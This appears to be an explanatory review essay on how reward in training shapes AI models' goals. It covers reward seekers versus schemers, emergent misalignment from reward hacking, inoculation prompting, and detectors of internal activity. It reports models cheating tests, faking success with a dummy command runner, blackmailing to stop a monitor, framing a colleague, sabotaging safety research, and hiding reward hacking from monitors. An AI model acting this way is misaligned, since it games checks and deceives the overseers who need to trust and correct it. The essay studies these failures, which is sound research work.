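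A language model starts with associations from text it has already been trained on, whereas a rat in a conditioning experiment may never have seen the lever before. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) describes an experiment in which Li and colleagues trained a model on documents that linked certain cheese preferences with pro-American values. When they then trained the model to have one of these traits, it acquired the other as well. Rewarding one behaviour could likewise strengthen a goal that never occurred alongside it in training, if the model already associates the two.

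### Which motivations survive training?

In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, Mallen and Shlegeris (2025) work backwards from motivations, rather than forwards from each reward as credit sharing does. They ask which motivations would lead a model to behave in ways that preserve those same motivations. They start with *cognitive patterns*, which are computations inside the model that influence its actions. Training gives a pattern more influence if it produces well-rewarded actions. A motivation is a pattern that favours actions the model believes will bring about a certain result.

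In their example, a coding model's reward is the number of tests it passes plus a score from a reward model. Suppose one of ten tests is wrong. A model whose goal is to write correct code passes nine, while a model whose goal is to pass tests passes all ten and can earn even more reward if it also aims to please the reward model. Training on a flawed reward therefore tends to select against the goal the engineers intended, as Christiano and Finnveden also argued.

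Mallen and Shlegeris identify three kinds of motivation that could earn the maximum reward. A reward seeker pursues reward itself. A schemer wants something else, such as long-term power, and earns reward so that it will still have influence later. A model could also have a mixture of narrower aims, such as passing tests and sounding polite, which together produce the best-rewarded behaviour. All three would act alike in training, but once people were using the model, a schemer might try to disable its oversight, while a model with a mixture of aims might behave as before.

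Training strengthens motivations that lead to rewarded actions, whether or not what the model wants resembles reward. Suppose a model wants to increase the reward number stored in a log file. If it can do this only by passing tests, training strengthens that motivation. If it learns to edit the file without affecting the number that the training algorithm uses, the edit earns no reward, so training won't reinforce it. Wireheading therefore persists through training only if it changes the reward that the algorithm receives.

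When tasks vary widely, a model with only a mixture of narrow aims may have none that suits a new kind of task, although it may know what would score well. Training on each such task can strengthen a more general motivation, such as reward seeking. But if engineers use only a few kinds of grader, one narrow aim for each may be enough.

Selection also starts from what the model is already like. Mallen and Shlegeris compare this to Bayesian inference, in which evidence changes prior odds. For example, suppose a model's intended goal starts with 99 times as much influence as reward seeking, and each badly graded task doubles the relative influence of reward seeking. After seven such tasks, reward seeking would have more influence than the intended goal. But if the model never tries the behaviour that the bad grader would reward, their relative influence doesn't change. Mallen and Shlegeris think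 that many current models keep habits from pretraining for this reason.

Their account includes a version of functional autonomy. A schemer that only ever has to earn reward in training might lose the rest of its plan, because training never uses it, and end up wanting reward for its own sake. Developers also select among models after training. They could offer a model a high reward for harmful behaviour to see whether it accepts. A reward seeker would accept, while a schemer that recognised the test would refuse. Such tests could remove reward seekers and leave the more dangerous schemers.

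The model's main weakness is that it can explain too many different outcomes. The rise in grader-following during o3's training fits selection for reward seeking, but a mixture or a strong prior could have explained the absence of a rise. A later note, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, also concedes that the account leaves out how AI systems might change their own motivations by reflecting on them, which could be the main cause of the motivations they end up with.

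### When learning to cheat changes more than cheating

In 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic trained models on programming tasks that the models could pass by cheating. Jose and Stastny describe how the models learned to cheat and also began to reason about harmful goals, cooperate with malicious users and sabotage safety research. Researchers call this spread from narrow to broad misbehaviour *emergent misalignment*.

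The Anthropic researchers then added an instruction during training that described cheating as acceptable, a method called *inoculation prompting*. The models still learned to cheat, but the misbehaviour did not spread. The scoring rule was the same with and without the instruction, so the reward alone did not determine what the models became.

Jose and Stastny repeated the experiment with Llama-3.3-70B and 103 programming problems whose tests were wrong. The model could pass by writing in the expected answers or by ending the program before the tests ran. Models that learned to do this eventually cheated almost every time. They also misbehaved more in other tests, such as one in which the model could blackmail someone to stop a monitoring system. With an instruction that made cheating acceptable, models that cheated misbehaved about as much as models that had never learned to cheat.

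One explanation is that a model draws a conclusion about itself. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute suggest that the model generalises from doing bad things to being a bad model. If the user has allowed the cheating, the model isn't doing anything bad, so it has no reason to generalise this way.

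Nevan Wichers and colleagues sketch an explanation in *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) that doesn't depend on what the model concludes. In their account, the instruction works because it leaves less for training to change. Suppose training raises cheating to 100%. If the model cheats 10% of the time at first, training has to add 90 percentage points. If the instruction already makes it cheat 80% of the time, training adds only 20. Even if that whole increase carries over to requests without the instruction, the model will then cheat on about 30% of them.

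Another of Jose and Stastny's experiments makes both explanations harder to accept as they stand. They trained the model on about 56,000 invented documents that described reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find weaknesses. The model came to approve of cheating, even when someone argued against it, and learned to cheat sooner. But after learning to cheat, it misbehaved more than models that had not seen the documents, so its stated belief did not have the protective effect of a direct instruction.

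Training a model on documents could influence what it learned later when the documents added a new association. Jose and Stastny trained a model on about 19,000 documents claiming that reward hackers judge actions by their consequences. After the model learned to cheat, it judged actions this way more often when answering ethical questions. Training the original model to cheat, without the documents, did not have this effect. They think pretraining had already linked cheating with malice too strongly for the documents to break that link. They used only one model and fairly little training on the documents, so more training might break it.

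Inoculation also protects a model less than it first appears to. Daniel Tan and colleagues report in *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) that models trained on insecure code with an instruction to be malicious behaved well without that instruction. But telling them that they wrote insecure code, or even secure code, brought back some of the misbehaviour. Dubiński and colleagues likewise found that a prompt could trigger misbehaviour if its form resembled the training instruction, even if it meant the opposite. This is more like a rat's response to a lever than an inference from the prompt's meaning. The effect was weaker when models trained on their own outputs or with written reasoning, conditions closer to how companies use reinforcement learning.

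### When the cheating doesn't spread

Other researchers have had trouble reproducing the spread from cheating to other misbehavior. Golechha and colleagues trained several open models that reliably learned to cheat, but the wider effects varied greatly. One small model invented a violation to frame a human colleague in 65% of tests, yet gave harmful answers to only 2.5% of a standard set of questions. Inoculation prompts did not clearly help, and the highest rates of misbehavior on two tests came from models that had received them.

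Yudelson and Ivanov, in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, found that learning to cheat on tasks led to almost no wider misbehaviour. They trained Kimi K2.5 and gpt-oss-120b on tasks that required many different ways of cheating. One model replaced the program that ran its commands with a dummy that always reported success. Both models cheated more on new tasks, but scored near zero on Anthropic's tests of wider misbehaviour, except on one test that Kimi sometimes failed even before training. The result did not change when the researchers told a model that cheating was evil and then rewarded it for cheating.

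This last result is some evidence against the idea that a model becomes bad because it sees itself breaking rules. But the models may have ignored the warning, since they never mentioned it in their reasoning. Yudelson and Ivanov also did not describe the ways of cheating to their models beforehand, in documents or prompts. They suspect such documents can teach a model to see cheating as a single trait that comes from a malicious character.

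They think their models learned a collection of tricks and a slight preference for using them, not a general desire for reward. On an unfamiliar task, the models often tried one trick and then gave up, even when a better one was available. However, Højmark and colleagues found in their belief test that gpt-oss-120b had become much more responsive to graders' preferences after similar training. A model may know what a grader wants and try to provide it without searching very hard for ways to exploit the grader.

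More varied training might make a model more or less likely to develop a general motive. Golechha and colleagues expected that a model would memorise tricks if it needed only a few, but develop general reward seeking if it needed many. Yudelson and Ivanov used more varied tricks and saw less spread. They suggest that a model trained on only a few tricks might come to see itself as a cheater, while one trained on many just learns what works on each task. Neither study varied the number of tricks while keeping everything else the same, so the question is open.

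### Rewarding behaviour and rewarding thoughts

In most AI training, the reward depends only on what the system does or what happens as a result. In *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes calls such reward functions "behaviorist" and argues that they can't distinguish a system that dislikes lying from one that dislikes getting caught. Both systems get the same reward when every lie is discovered. When a lie goes undiscovered and helps with the task, the dishonest system gets more reward, so training favours it.

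Byrnes thinks human brains also use a reward function that depends on thoughts. Someone can feel rewarded when they realise that a confusing remark an hour ago was a compliment, although nothing outside them has changed. People also feel proud when they imagine their friends would approve of them. Such rewards can discourage a person from cheating a stranger even when no one will know.

A reward based on a model's thoughts would help shape its goals because it could distinguish between motives that produce the same behaviour. An engineer might reward a coding model for correct programs only when its internal activity showed that it was trying to solve the problem. But the model could then learn to produce whatever activity the detector looked for. In the OpenAI experiment that penalised a model for writing about reward hacking, the model similarly stopped writing about it but kept doing it.

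Mallen and Shlegeris are somewhat more hopeful about detectors that read a network's internal activity, because a model may have little deliberate control over that activity. They acknowledge that training could still change the model in ways that fool the detector, even if the model doesn't plan to. Byrnes doesn't claim to know how to build a safe reward of this kind, so his argument is stronger as a criticism of rewards based on behaviour than as a plan for replacing them.

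### How well each view explains learned goals

The view that reward relieves a need is the worst at explaining where a system's goals come from. It doesn't explain why rats with the same food and training pursue different things, and language models have no need that could determine their goals. The pleasure view is hard to test here. Perhaps sign-trackers enjoy the lever, but no one has identified anything like "liking" in a language model, so we can't use the view to predict which goal a model will learn.

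The incentive view best explains sign-tracking, including the effect of dopamine. It also offers a natural explanation for why some prompts trigger misbehaviour because they look like a training instruction, regardless of their meaning. But an ordinary learned association would produce the same misbehaviour, and none of these experiments shows the changing gain that distinguishes "wanting" from a stored value.

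If reward is evidence, its effect should depend on what the learner believes about it, and inoculation prompting seems to work that way. The implanted documents count against this view, because the model had accepted that cheating was harmless, yet training still affected it as though cheating were a sign of malice. De Font-Reaulx could reply that the theory applies only to rational agents.

The AI results best fit the view that reward is only a training signal, which strengthens patterns a network already has. The same score can therefore lead one model to cheat only on the task and another to become broadly malicious. Reward can also become a goal on this view, if the network represents it and acting on that representation leads to more reward. But researchers can rarely use the view to predict what a model will learn. They could test it by measuring how strongly several models associate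 cheating with malice before training, then checking whether misbehaviour spreads furthest in the models with the strongest association.
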